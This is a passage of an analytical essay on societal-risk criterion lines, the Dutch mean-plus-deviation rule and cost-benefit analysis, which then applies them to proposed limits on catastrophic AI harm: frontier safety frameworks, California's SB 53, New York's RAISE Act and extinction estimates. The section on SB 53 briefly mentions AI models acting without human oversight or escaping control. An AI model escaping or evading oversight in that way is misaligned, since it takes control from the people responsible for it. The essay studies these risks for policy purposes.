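An exponent can be consistent and still be wrong. The surveys of rail and road users implied exponents close to 1, and HSE stopped relying on its risk integral partly for that kind of reason. O'Donnell adds that risk integrals are not easy to interpret and lose accuracy because the estimates for the largest accidents are the most uncertain. An exponent of 1.4 gives those accidents the most extra weight.

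### The Dutch rule: average plus deviation

The Dutch committee that advised on flood defences reached a slope of −2 without choosing an exponent. The slope follows from the national limit that TU Delft divides among sites:

E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ 100β

E(N) and σ(N) are the expected value and standard deviation of the number of deaths per year from one kind of activity. As before, k is the index of risk aversion and β is the policy factor.

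Take one site with one possible accident, which kills N people with probability p in a year. Its expected deaths are p × N, and its standard deviation is

N × √[p(1 − p)]

For a rare accident, 1 − p is almost 1, so the deviation is about N × √p, which is much larger than the average, N × p. If p is 1 in 10,000, √p is 1 in 100, so the deviation is 100 times the average, and the average hardly affects the result.

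If there are N_A such sites and their accidents are independent, their variances add up, and the national deviation is N × √(N_A × p). Ignoring the average, the rule becomes

k × N × √(N_A × p) ≤ 100β

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p ≤ [100β / (k × √N_A)]² / N²

The slope of −2 comes from the squaring. That slope makes a death in an accident that kills 100 people count 100 times as much as a single death, although nobody had to decide on that weighting.

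With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, this is the Dutch line for industrial sites, 0.001 / N². Ignoring the average makes little difference. If each of the 1,000 sites had one possible accident, which would kill ten people and had the highest frequency the line allows, the score with the average included would be 3.1, against a limit of 3.

Whether this formula justifies the Dutch line depends on the choice of the policy factor β. TU Delft's list gives a β of 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for living near a factory or a filling station for liquefied gas. With 0.01, the line would be about 0.00011 / N², nine times stricter than the real one. For 100 dike rings and a β of 0.1, it would be 0.11 / N². The textbook says only that the rule corresponds to the Dutch criterion if β is 0.03, so the formula shows which values are compatible with the line but doesn't explain why the government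 chose it.

Jongejan also questions what β measures. The committee based it largely on whether people expose themselves voluntarily. A poor man who has to drive an old, unsafe car to work accepts a high risk because he has no alternative. Jongejan would rather base β on the alternatives, the cost of reducing the risk and the benefits of the activity.

One of TU Delft's two systems has a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person, and the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Their expected deaths are the same, but with k = 3 they score 0.31 and 3.01. The textbook prints the variance as p(1 − p)N, which would give both systems a standard deviation of about 0.1 and hide the difference. The correct formula is p(1 − p)N².

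The rule has a serious flaw, because a regulator who followed it with k = 3 would choose one certain death over a 0.9 chance of one death. The 0.9 chance has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so it scores 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.8. The certain death has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, so it gets the lower, preferred score of 1.

With k = 3, any probability between 0.1 and 1 of killing one person scores worse than killing that person for certain, because the rule penalises spread in the number of deaths and a certain outcome has none.

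A defender can point out that industrial accidents are rare. Adding deaths to an outcome lowers the score only if that outcome is below the average by more than a third of the standard deviation. For the invented site, the average is 0.014 and the standard deviation is 0.95, so the outcome would have to be about 0.32 below the average, and a year without deaths is only 0.014 below it. The flaw does matter for activities that kill people every year. If the committee's rule covered road traffic, the government could improve the score by allowing more deaths in the years that have the fewest.

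The rule also fails the combination test that Evans and Verlander applied to criterion lines. When independent sites are combined, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is less than the sum of the individual ones. If two similar plants each exceed their limits by 20%, their combined deviation is only 1.41 times that of one plant, which is 15% below the sum of the two limits. A regulator can avoid this by limiting the variance itself, which for rare accidents is almost equal to the expected square of the number of deaths. But this is the weighted sum from the previous section with an exponent of 2, and the regulator would still have to justify that exponent.

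By the committee's rule, the invented site scores 0.014 + 3 × 0.95, or 2.86. The budget for all 1,000 Dutch sites together is 3. A thousand copies of this site would fit that budget only if every accident were about 900 times rarer.

### Cost-benefit analysis with the other harm included

Even a well-designed limit takes no account of what it costs to meet. Evans and Verlander wrote of minimising expected disutility, but a regulator who did only that would always choose the safest option, whatever its cost. Cost-benefit analysis includes that cost. It also makes an exponent unnecessary, because the analyst can list evacuation, closure and clean-up as separate costs, as Høj recommends.

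In its guidance, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It said the benefits of a safety measure might also include avoiding clean-up costs, lost assets and higher insurance premiums. The next table applies that value to the invented site, with invented figures for the other harm.

| Accident | Deaths, per year | Other harm if it happens | Other harm, per year | Total per year |
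|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | £9,900 | £2 million | £4,000 | £13,900 |
| Explosion | £6,600 | £40 million | £8,000 | £14,600 |
| Gas release | £6,600 | £600 million | £12,000 | £18,600 |

Including the other harm raises the total from £23,100 to £47,100 a year and makes the gas release the most costly accident. Large accidents still get extra weight, but the reason is explicit, and a reader who thinks £600 million is too much for an evacuation can change that figure.

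Over 25 years, eliminating the gas release would prevent only £465,000 of harm, before discounting future years. In Britain, however, an operator must adopt a measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. HSE assumed that the permitted ratio of cost to benefit should be at least 1 and should rise as a site approaches the intolerable level, with 10 as a suggested maximum. At a ratio of 10, the operator would have to spend up to £4.65 million to eliminate the release.

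This ratio also adds caution without an exponent, since it applies equally to the fire and the release. But it depends on the site's total risk, and so on where the site ends. Below the lower threshold, HSE set the ratio at zero, apart from obvious and cheap measures, so a company could in principle escape the duty to spend by splitting its plant into enough pieces.

Suppose the operator of the invented site can afford one of three equally priced measures. The first would halve the frequency of the fire, the second would halve the frequency of the gas release, and the third would move the nearest homes, so that a release would kill 100 people instead of 200 but still force the same evacuation.

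| Measure | v on the line 0.01 / n (now 0.67) | Fall in expected deaths | Fall in expected disutility, exponent 1.4 | Fall in average plus three deviations | Harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the frequency of the fire | 0.44 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.02 | £6,950 |
| Halve the frequency of the release | 0.66 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.73 | £9,300 |
| Move the nearest homes | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.021 | 1.21 | £3,300 |

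The F-N test and expected deaths both favour acting on the fire. Both scale-averse scores favour moving the homes, and cost-benefit analysis favours making the release rarer, because that also makes the evacuation rarer. Moving the homes leaves v unchanged, although it would prevent 100 deaths if the release happened.

The cost-benefit ranking depends on the £600 million figure for the release's other harm. If that harm were only £200 million, halving the release's frequency would be worth £5,300 a year and the fire would come first. Jongejan warns that valuing the effect of a large accident on social life can be "hugely complicated". The results also depend on choices such as the discount rate, and he doubts that the analysis will help much when the parties cannot agree on these. He suggests showing how the answer changes under different assumptions, or listing separately the harms that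 nobody can price, so that politicians can weigh them against the rest.

Jongejan points out that an analysis based on average losses assumes that everyone who could suffer a loss has full insurance at a fair price. Dutch householders could not buy this insurance against large floods. For people who would lose their homes and receive nothing, the burden of the risk is greater than their average loss. This is a sound argument for valuing large accidents above the expected loss, but it concerns property and compensation, and an analyst can include it without changing the weight given to a death.

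Cost-benefit analysis also has the advantage over the other rules that it can include effects outside the site. After a disaster at a fireworks depot in Enschede, the Dutch government tightened its rules for such plants. Jongejan cites an advisory body's view that this may have reduced public safety by increasing the transport of fireworks and leading to uncontrolled storage in trucks. An F-N curve for the depot would have shown only an improvement.

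### Keeping the line as a screen

Jongejan concludes that F-N criteria are hard to reconcile with expected utility theory but could be practical tools for roughly balancing risk against other interests. Many regulators already treat them this way. Dutch authorities have to justify exceeding their line and, according to TU Delft, also accepting a risk below it. HSE used its scores to decide how detailed an operator's risk assessment should be. Its policy was not to enforce measures where societal risk was the only concern. It asked companies to adopt cheap improvements voluntarily and hoped for larger ones when old plant was replaced.

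O'Donnell's trial scheme for planning advice worked in a similar way. HSE's initial advice on new housing would depend on where the site's curve lay among three parallel lines, and HSE would advise firmly against building if the curve was well above the top line. O'Donnell takes such a curve as a sign of high expected deaths, and the mathematics supports this. If a curve is five times as high as the line k / n at any point, the site has at least 5k expected deaths a year.

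Being below the line is a less reliable sign of low expected deaths, because a site there can have up to 7.5k expected deaths a year if its accidents kill at most 1,000 people. A regulator can allow for this by lowering the line, to about 0.0013 / n if it wants to review every site of this kind with more than 0.01 expected deaths a year. The invented site would then have a v of 5 and would correctly go to review, since its expected deaths are 0.014 a year. Some sites with much lower totals would also go to review, which wastes time but does not put anyone at risk.

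The screen saves work only when nobody has the whole curve, because an analyst who has drawn it can calculate the expected deaths from the same list of accidents in a minute. HSE's quick method, for example, needed only the frequency and death toll of the worst accident and assumed a slope of −1 for everything smaller. It tended to overestimate the frequency of the worst accident where a gas cloud could kill very many people. Fowler and colleagues thought this unimportant for screening and ranking, but wanted a more accurate method for comparing safety measures.

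Supporters of the criterion line also point out that an F-N curve shows whether a site's risk comes mostly from frequent small accidents or rare large ones. That is a good reason to draw the curve, but a planner can get this information from it without a criterion line.

Unlike a limit on total expected deaths, the line limits rare, large accidents separately from the rest. Suppose the operator of the invented site eliminated the fire and the explosion but let the gas release become 3.5 times as frequent. Expected deaths would still be 0.014 a year, so the change would not affect whether the site met a limit on the total. On the line 0.01 / n, however, v would rise from 0.67 to 1.4 and the site would fail.

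Whether that is a good result depends on why the regulator wants to limit large accidents separately. The swap is acceptable to someone who counts every death equally, but not to someone who thinks that 200 deaths at once would overwhelm the region's hospitals. A limit at one size of accident may be enough to address that concern. The British benchmark, 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths, is such a limit. As a single point, it also passes the combination test, because the frequencies of accidents above a fixed size add up, and the contradictions appear when a regulator extends the point into a line.

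Other combinations of limits can be inconsistent too. Suppose a regulator allows each plant at most 0.075 expected deaths a year and also applies the 50-death benchmark, which allows each plant a frequency of 0.0002 a year. One plant has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill one person, so it fails the limit on expected deaths. Another has an accident that kills 50 people with a frequency of 0.0003 a year, so it fails the benchmark. If the regulator combines the two plants and adds their allowances, they pass both tests, with 0.1 + 0.015 = 0.115 expected deaths a year against a limit of 0.15, and a 50-death accident frequency of 0.0003 against 0.0004.

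An F-N line in effect sets a separate limit for every number of deaths, so this kind of conflict can arise in many more ways. But anyone who wants to cap both the average and the worst accidents, without trading one against the other, faces the same difficulty. The only way to avoid it is to combine both concerns in one disutility function, for example by counting each death once and adding a fixed penalty for any accident with 50 or more deaths.

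Using the line as a screen answers the complaint that the test ignores most of what is known about a site, provided that the reviewer then considers the full list of accidents, the costs and the alternatives. It also reduces the harm from inconsistent verdicts, since a wrong result leads to an unnecessary or missed review instead of a wrong decision. The inconsistency remains, however, because a company could still avoid a review by splitting a site in two, so the regulator has to fix site boundaries in advance. If the line is instead a limit that no site may exceed, whatever the benefits, the original objection applies in full because the verdict is final.

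A regulator who uses the line only to decide which sites to review must still choose its slope. With a limit of 1 in 100 a year at one death, the invented site would pass without a review at slope −1, but at slope −2 it would be at 80 times the limit and near the top of an inspector's list. A regulator who doubts that large accidents deserve extra weight but uses slope −2 would send inspectors to the wrong sites.

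## What would the choice of slope mean for limits on AI catastrophes?

Engineers usually draw criterion lines for accidents that kill ten to a few thousand people. Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) fear that it could kill far more, possibly everyone. Since 2024, researchers, companies and lawmakers have tried to set limits on that kind of harm, but few of these limits include the probability needed to define a slope.

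### Proposals since 2024

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compared two ways to limit the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers extra safeguards, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a given size of harm. They preferred risk thresholds in principle but thought the probabilities too hard to estimate reliably, so they advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds.

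They also looked at how older industries treat large harms. They cite the Dutch rule, which divides by N², as a way to be more averse to larger harms, and report that limits for 1,000 deaths range from 10^-6 to 10^-11 a year. The British line allows 10^-5 a year, which is looser than anything in that range. A company following existing practice could therefore justify very different limits depending on which industry it chose as its model.

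*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests sorting harms into bands (up to 10 deaths, 11 to 100, and so on, to 10 million), estimating the likelihood of each, and marking the intolerable combinations. Such a table implies a slope. If the highest tolerable likelihood falls tenfold from each band to the next, the slope is −1, and if it falls a hundredfold, the slope is −2. Beyond the last band, the limit stays constant.

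Raman and colleagues don't fill in the table. They recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, and most of these thresholds are capabilities, such as being substantially more useful than existing sources to someone planning a chemical or biological attack.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, explains the missing probabilities in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation regulators can cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have records of past failures. AI developers have no such records and may face kinds of failure that nobody has seen before.

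*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that most developers still used capabilities as a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argued that phrases like "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently.

Some company rules mention the size of the harm. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's framework defined "severe harm" as the death or injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An example at its highest risk level involved millions of deaths. But OpenAI gave no probability for either, so a reader cannot tell how much rarer the larger harm has to be.

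Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to proceed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the risk tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and fixed in advance, but that each developer chooses how much risk it accepts. Two signatories could accept very different chances of a pandemic that kills a million people and both comply. Raman and colleagues think companies should not make this choice alone, and cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds.

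### A cut-off at 50 people

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

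The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same cut-off. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Earlier drafts in both states had higher cut-offs. A New York State Senate text used 100 or more people, and a version of SB 53 analysed by a California State Assembly committee used more than 100.

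HSE's benchmark for chemical sites also concerns about 50 people, but it includes a frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year, where the two American states' definitions have only the word "material". Suppose a state borrowed HSE's number and forbade any model with more than a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of killing over 50 people. That rule is a single point on an F-N chart. It also limits larger accidents, because F never rises as the number of deaths grows, but the limit is the same 1 in 5,000 a year for all of them.

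Above the cut-off, the rule has a slope of zero, so it allows the same yearly chance of an accident however many people would die. Two AI models that each have one possible accident, with a yearly chance of 1 in 6,000, would both pass even if one accident would kill 60 people and the other 6 billion. The expected deaths would be 0.01 a year for the first model and 1 million a year for the second.

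The next table compares this rule with two lines that pass through the same benchmark. Each entry is the highest tolerable frequency per year.

| Deaths (n or more) | Single point | Slope −1 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8.2 billion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 820 billion | 1 in 130 billion billion |

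At 60 deaths the three rules hardly differ, so a legislator thinking of accidents that size would not notice anything missing.

A fair defence of the cut-off in the state laws is that it determines which dangers a large developer must assess, plan for and report, and does not serve as a limit. A danger to 60 people deserves a plan as much as a danger to billions. Developers set their own thresholds, which may have several tiers, so a company can make its rules stricter for larger harms.

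New York may go further with a State Senate bill that would have a state office set minimum standards by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill was in committee in May 2026, according to LegiList's tracking page, *S 10456* (2026). If it passes, the office will have to decide whether a level of risk that is reasonable for a catastrophe that kills 60 people is also reasonable for one that kills a million.

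The cut-off also varies between documents. The British government's risk register counts an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example. Under a single-point rule, this choice determines which accidents the limit covers. A developer whose model could kill 900 people would face a limit in California but not under the British definition.

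### Extending the lines to everyone on Earth

No regulator designed a criterion line for human extinction, but the existing formulas can be applied to it. For 8.2 billion deaths, the British line, 0.01 / n, allows a frequency of about 10^-12 a year, or once in 820 billion years. The Dutch line, 0.001 / n², allows about 10^-23 a year.

Some experts' estimates are far above both. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he judges current models low-risk, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation ("AISN #81", September 2026). A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year.

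*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects lower figures. In March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, about 3 percentage points of which came from AI. An illustrative optimistic scenario in the paper has a risk of about 0.01%, which the table spreads over 100 years.

| Estimate of extinction from AI | Chance per year | Multiple of the British limit | Multiple of the Dutch limit |
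|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% in a decade | over 1% | 9 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
| Metaculus: 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 330 million | 3 × 10^19 |
| Optimistic scenario: 0.01% in a century | 1 in 1 million | 820,000 | 7 × 10^16 |

Every estimate fails on both lines, so the choice of slope does not change the result. Hubinger's estimate would fail on any downward-sloping line that starts at the same point as the British one. The British line allows an accident that kills one person at most once in 100 years, and his estimated frequency for the death of everyone is slightly higher than that.

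The same conclusion follows without any view about large accidents, because a 1% yearly chance of extinction is also a 1% yearly chance of death for each person. That is 100 times HSE's limit for members of the public.

These lines apply to single industrial sites, and a society might accept more risk from a technology that affects everyone. Raising the British line a millionfold would still leave Hubinger's estimate 8,600 times too high. The optimistic scenario would fall below that raised line, which has a slope of −1, but far above the Dutch line raised by the same factor. So the slope can affect whether an extinction risk meets the limit, but only for someone who holds a very low estimate of the risk and would accept a limit far above any in use.

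Other well-known estimates are harder to place on the graph because they are not strictly about extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who put the chance of something going badly wrong on a civilisational scale at 10% to 25%.

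The flaw in the Dutch rule of average deaths plus three standard deviations also matters for figures of this size, because a certain loss can get a lower, and so better, score than an uncertain one. Over a decade, a 20% chance that everyone dies scores 1.4 times the population and certain extinction scores 1 times the population, so a regulator who followed the rule would choose certain extinction.

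Nobody could verify that a developer met a limit of 10^-12 a year, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument would be far larger. Even a 1 in 1 million chance of a mistake that hid a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would put the developer about 800 times above the British limit. In practice, a regulator who adopted the limit would be judging how reliable the argument is and would have no use for the line.

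### Accidents between a few hundred deaths and a few million

The slope matters most for events that are much larger than an industrial accident but far short of extinction. The next table uses invented frequencies. Each row describes a developer whose models could cause only one event, and compares that event's frequency with the two lines through the British benchmark.

| Event | Frequency per year | Multiple of the limit, slope −1 | Multiple of the limit, slope −2 |
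|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack, 200 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Engineered pandemic, 1 million deaths | 1 in 500 million | 0.2 | 4,000 |
| Extinction | 1 in 1 million | 820,000 | 130 trillion |

The attack and the pandemic each account for 0.002 expected deaths a year. With a slope of −1, both developers pass comfortably, but with a slope of −2, the second developer would have to make the pandemic 4,000 times rarer to pass.

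The case for slope −2 is weak even for a pandemic. If a pandemic killed a million people, that slope would count each death as much as a million separate deaths, and no survey comes close to supporting that. The pandemic's other harms justify a much smaller increase in the exponent. Suppose it also cost 10 trillion Swiss francs, about a tenth of a year's world output. At Høj's 7 million francs per death, that equals 1.4 million further deaths, which raises the exponent from 1 to only 1.06. An event that stopped whole countries from functioning would justify a higher exponent, as Sunstein argued for 200 million deaths.

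Estimates for this range are also poor, and a steep slope magnifies errors in the death toll. Raman and colleagues expect estimates of rare and novel catastrophes to span a very wide range instead of forming a clear line.

Their remedy is a margin of safety, such as requiring that the upper end of the estimated range, and not only the average, be below the threshold. Suppose analysts' average estimate of the yearly chance of a 1,000-death attack is 1 in 10 million, with an upper bound of 1 in 50,000. The average is 100 times below the British limit of 1 in 100,000, but the upper bound is twice the limit, so the developer would fail. Unlike a steep slope, this margin shrinks as the evidence improves.

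Some harms from AI would not appear on an F-N chart because, like the asbestos deaths of the last century, they do not come from a single accident. Raman and colleagues include large-scale discrimination and mass unemployment among intolerable risks, and argue that small harms can accumulate to a severe total.

### People who would never be born

Extinction would also mean that no later generations would live. Koessler and colleagues raise future generations as a consideration in setting limits, and *Dimensional Characterization* separates existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, from other catastrophic risk.

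Suppose, for illustration, that 100 trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived. If each of them counts as much as a person alive today, extinction is about 12,000 times as bad as the 8.2 billion deaths alone. All of this extra weight comes from the deaths of the last survivors, because an accident that kills a million people, or even a billion, leaves enough survivors for the population to recover.

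The argument therefore supports a sudden drop in the limit at the right-hand end of the graph rather than a steeper line. Fitting a straight line to the 12,000-fold weight would give an exponent of 1.41, which would count a million-death pandemic as about 300 million deaths. Concern for future people doesn't justify that weighting.

Many people reject the premise. One common view is that a person who never exists loses nothing, so extinction is bad because of the people it kills and perhaps because it ends projects they cared about. Those who accept the premise disagree about the number by many powers of ten. Neither dispute affects the comparison with criterion lines, because the estimates in the table already fail the criteria when only living people are counted.

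The argument also applies to outcomes that kill few people. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could destroy humanity's long-term potential, but it would appear far to the left on an F-N chart, among minor accidents.

### Lives that AI might save

A criterion line does not account for benefits. Raman and colleagues think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, but they want regulators to weigh benefits against risks below that level. Koessler and colleagues discuss weighing risks and benefits more generally, and *The Economics of p(doom)* examines what extinction probability a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

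Suppose AI medicine would prevent 1 million deaths a year, one at a time. The table gives the yearly chance of extinction that would exactly cancel this benefit.

| How the planner counts | Break-even chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| Each death once | 1 in 8,200 |
| Each death once, plus 100 trillion future people | 1 in 100 million |
| Squared deaths in each event (exponent 2) | 1 in 67 trillion |

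The exponent matters a great deal here, even for extinction, because the planner is comparing one enormous accident with many single deaths. A planner who counts each death once would accept a risk 100 million times higher than the British line allows.

Even that planner could not accept a 1% yearly risk of extinction for long, because it amounts to about 82 million expected deaths a year, and only about 60 million people die each year from all causes. If the risk ended after ten years, it would total about a 10% chance of extinction, or 820 million expected deaths. A technology that prevented 30 million deaths a year would offset those deaths in about 27 years.

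But a planner can usually also choose to go more slowly. A year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, and would be justified if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the probability of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These figures are inputs to a scenario, not measurements, but they show how large a reduction some forecasters think possible. One ninetieth of that reduction would still justify the delay.

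### Many models and many developers

AI regulators will have to decide whose risk a limit covers, just as chemical regulators have to decide where one site ends. Suppose 20 frontier models are in use, and each just meets a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the chance of an event that kills more than 50 people. If their risks are separate, the chance that the public faces such an event is about 1 in 250 a year.

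A cap on each company's risk limits the total risk only if the regulator also controls the number of companies or lowers the cap as new ones arrive. If five companies each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 41%. With ten companies it is 65%.

The accident frequencies of separate chemical plants can be added together, but the risks from separate AI models may not add in this way. A terrorist who wants help with a nerve agent needs only one capable model. If two developers release equally helpful models, each can truthfully argue that its own adds no risk because the other is available, even though the two releases together may have made an attack much more likely.

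This problem follows from what developers call marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to what already exists. In mid-2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that its members used different baselines. Meta asked whether a model enabled "net new" outcomes, while Anthropic compared its models with the situation in 2023 before counting safeguards. OpenAI allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a comparable model without them, as long as overall risk did not meaningfully increase and OpenAI announced the change.

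If a rule lets each new model raise the chance of a mass attack by 10% over the current level, ten releases multiply that chance by 2.6 and 20 releases by 6.7, even though every model passes the rule. The Forum calls this danger "risk creep", and Raman and colleagues call it a slippery slope. They worry most about open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot withdraw.

The Forum favors a moving baseline, arguing that a fixed one would handicap careful developers while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a real problem for a company acting alone, and a reason for a regulator to remove the handicap by applying one fixed baseline to every company.

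Models can also be more dangerous when used together. Raman and colleagues cite research in which a group of open models outperformed single specialised models on various tasks, so testing each model alone may understate what an attacker could do with several. If so, adding up the separate results would give too low a total, whatever the slope.

A regulator could instead set one limit for all frontier models and divide it among developers, as Jongejan did with Dutch roads. US regulators moved in this direction for rocket launches when they merged three separate limits into one, an example that Koessler and colleagues mention. Raman and colleagues, citing the same work, add that a limit should be stricter when an assessment covers only a few of the ways harm could occur. A developer that has studied only three kinds of attack should not use up the allowance for every kind of attack.

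Under a shared limit, the slope determines how much joint failures matter, as it does for dike rings that flood in the same storm. In AI, ten developers' models could share a weakness that attackers exploit in all of them at once. A regulator who chose a slope of −2 out of concern about such an attack, but tested each developer separately, would miss the combined harm.
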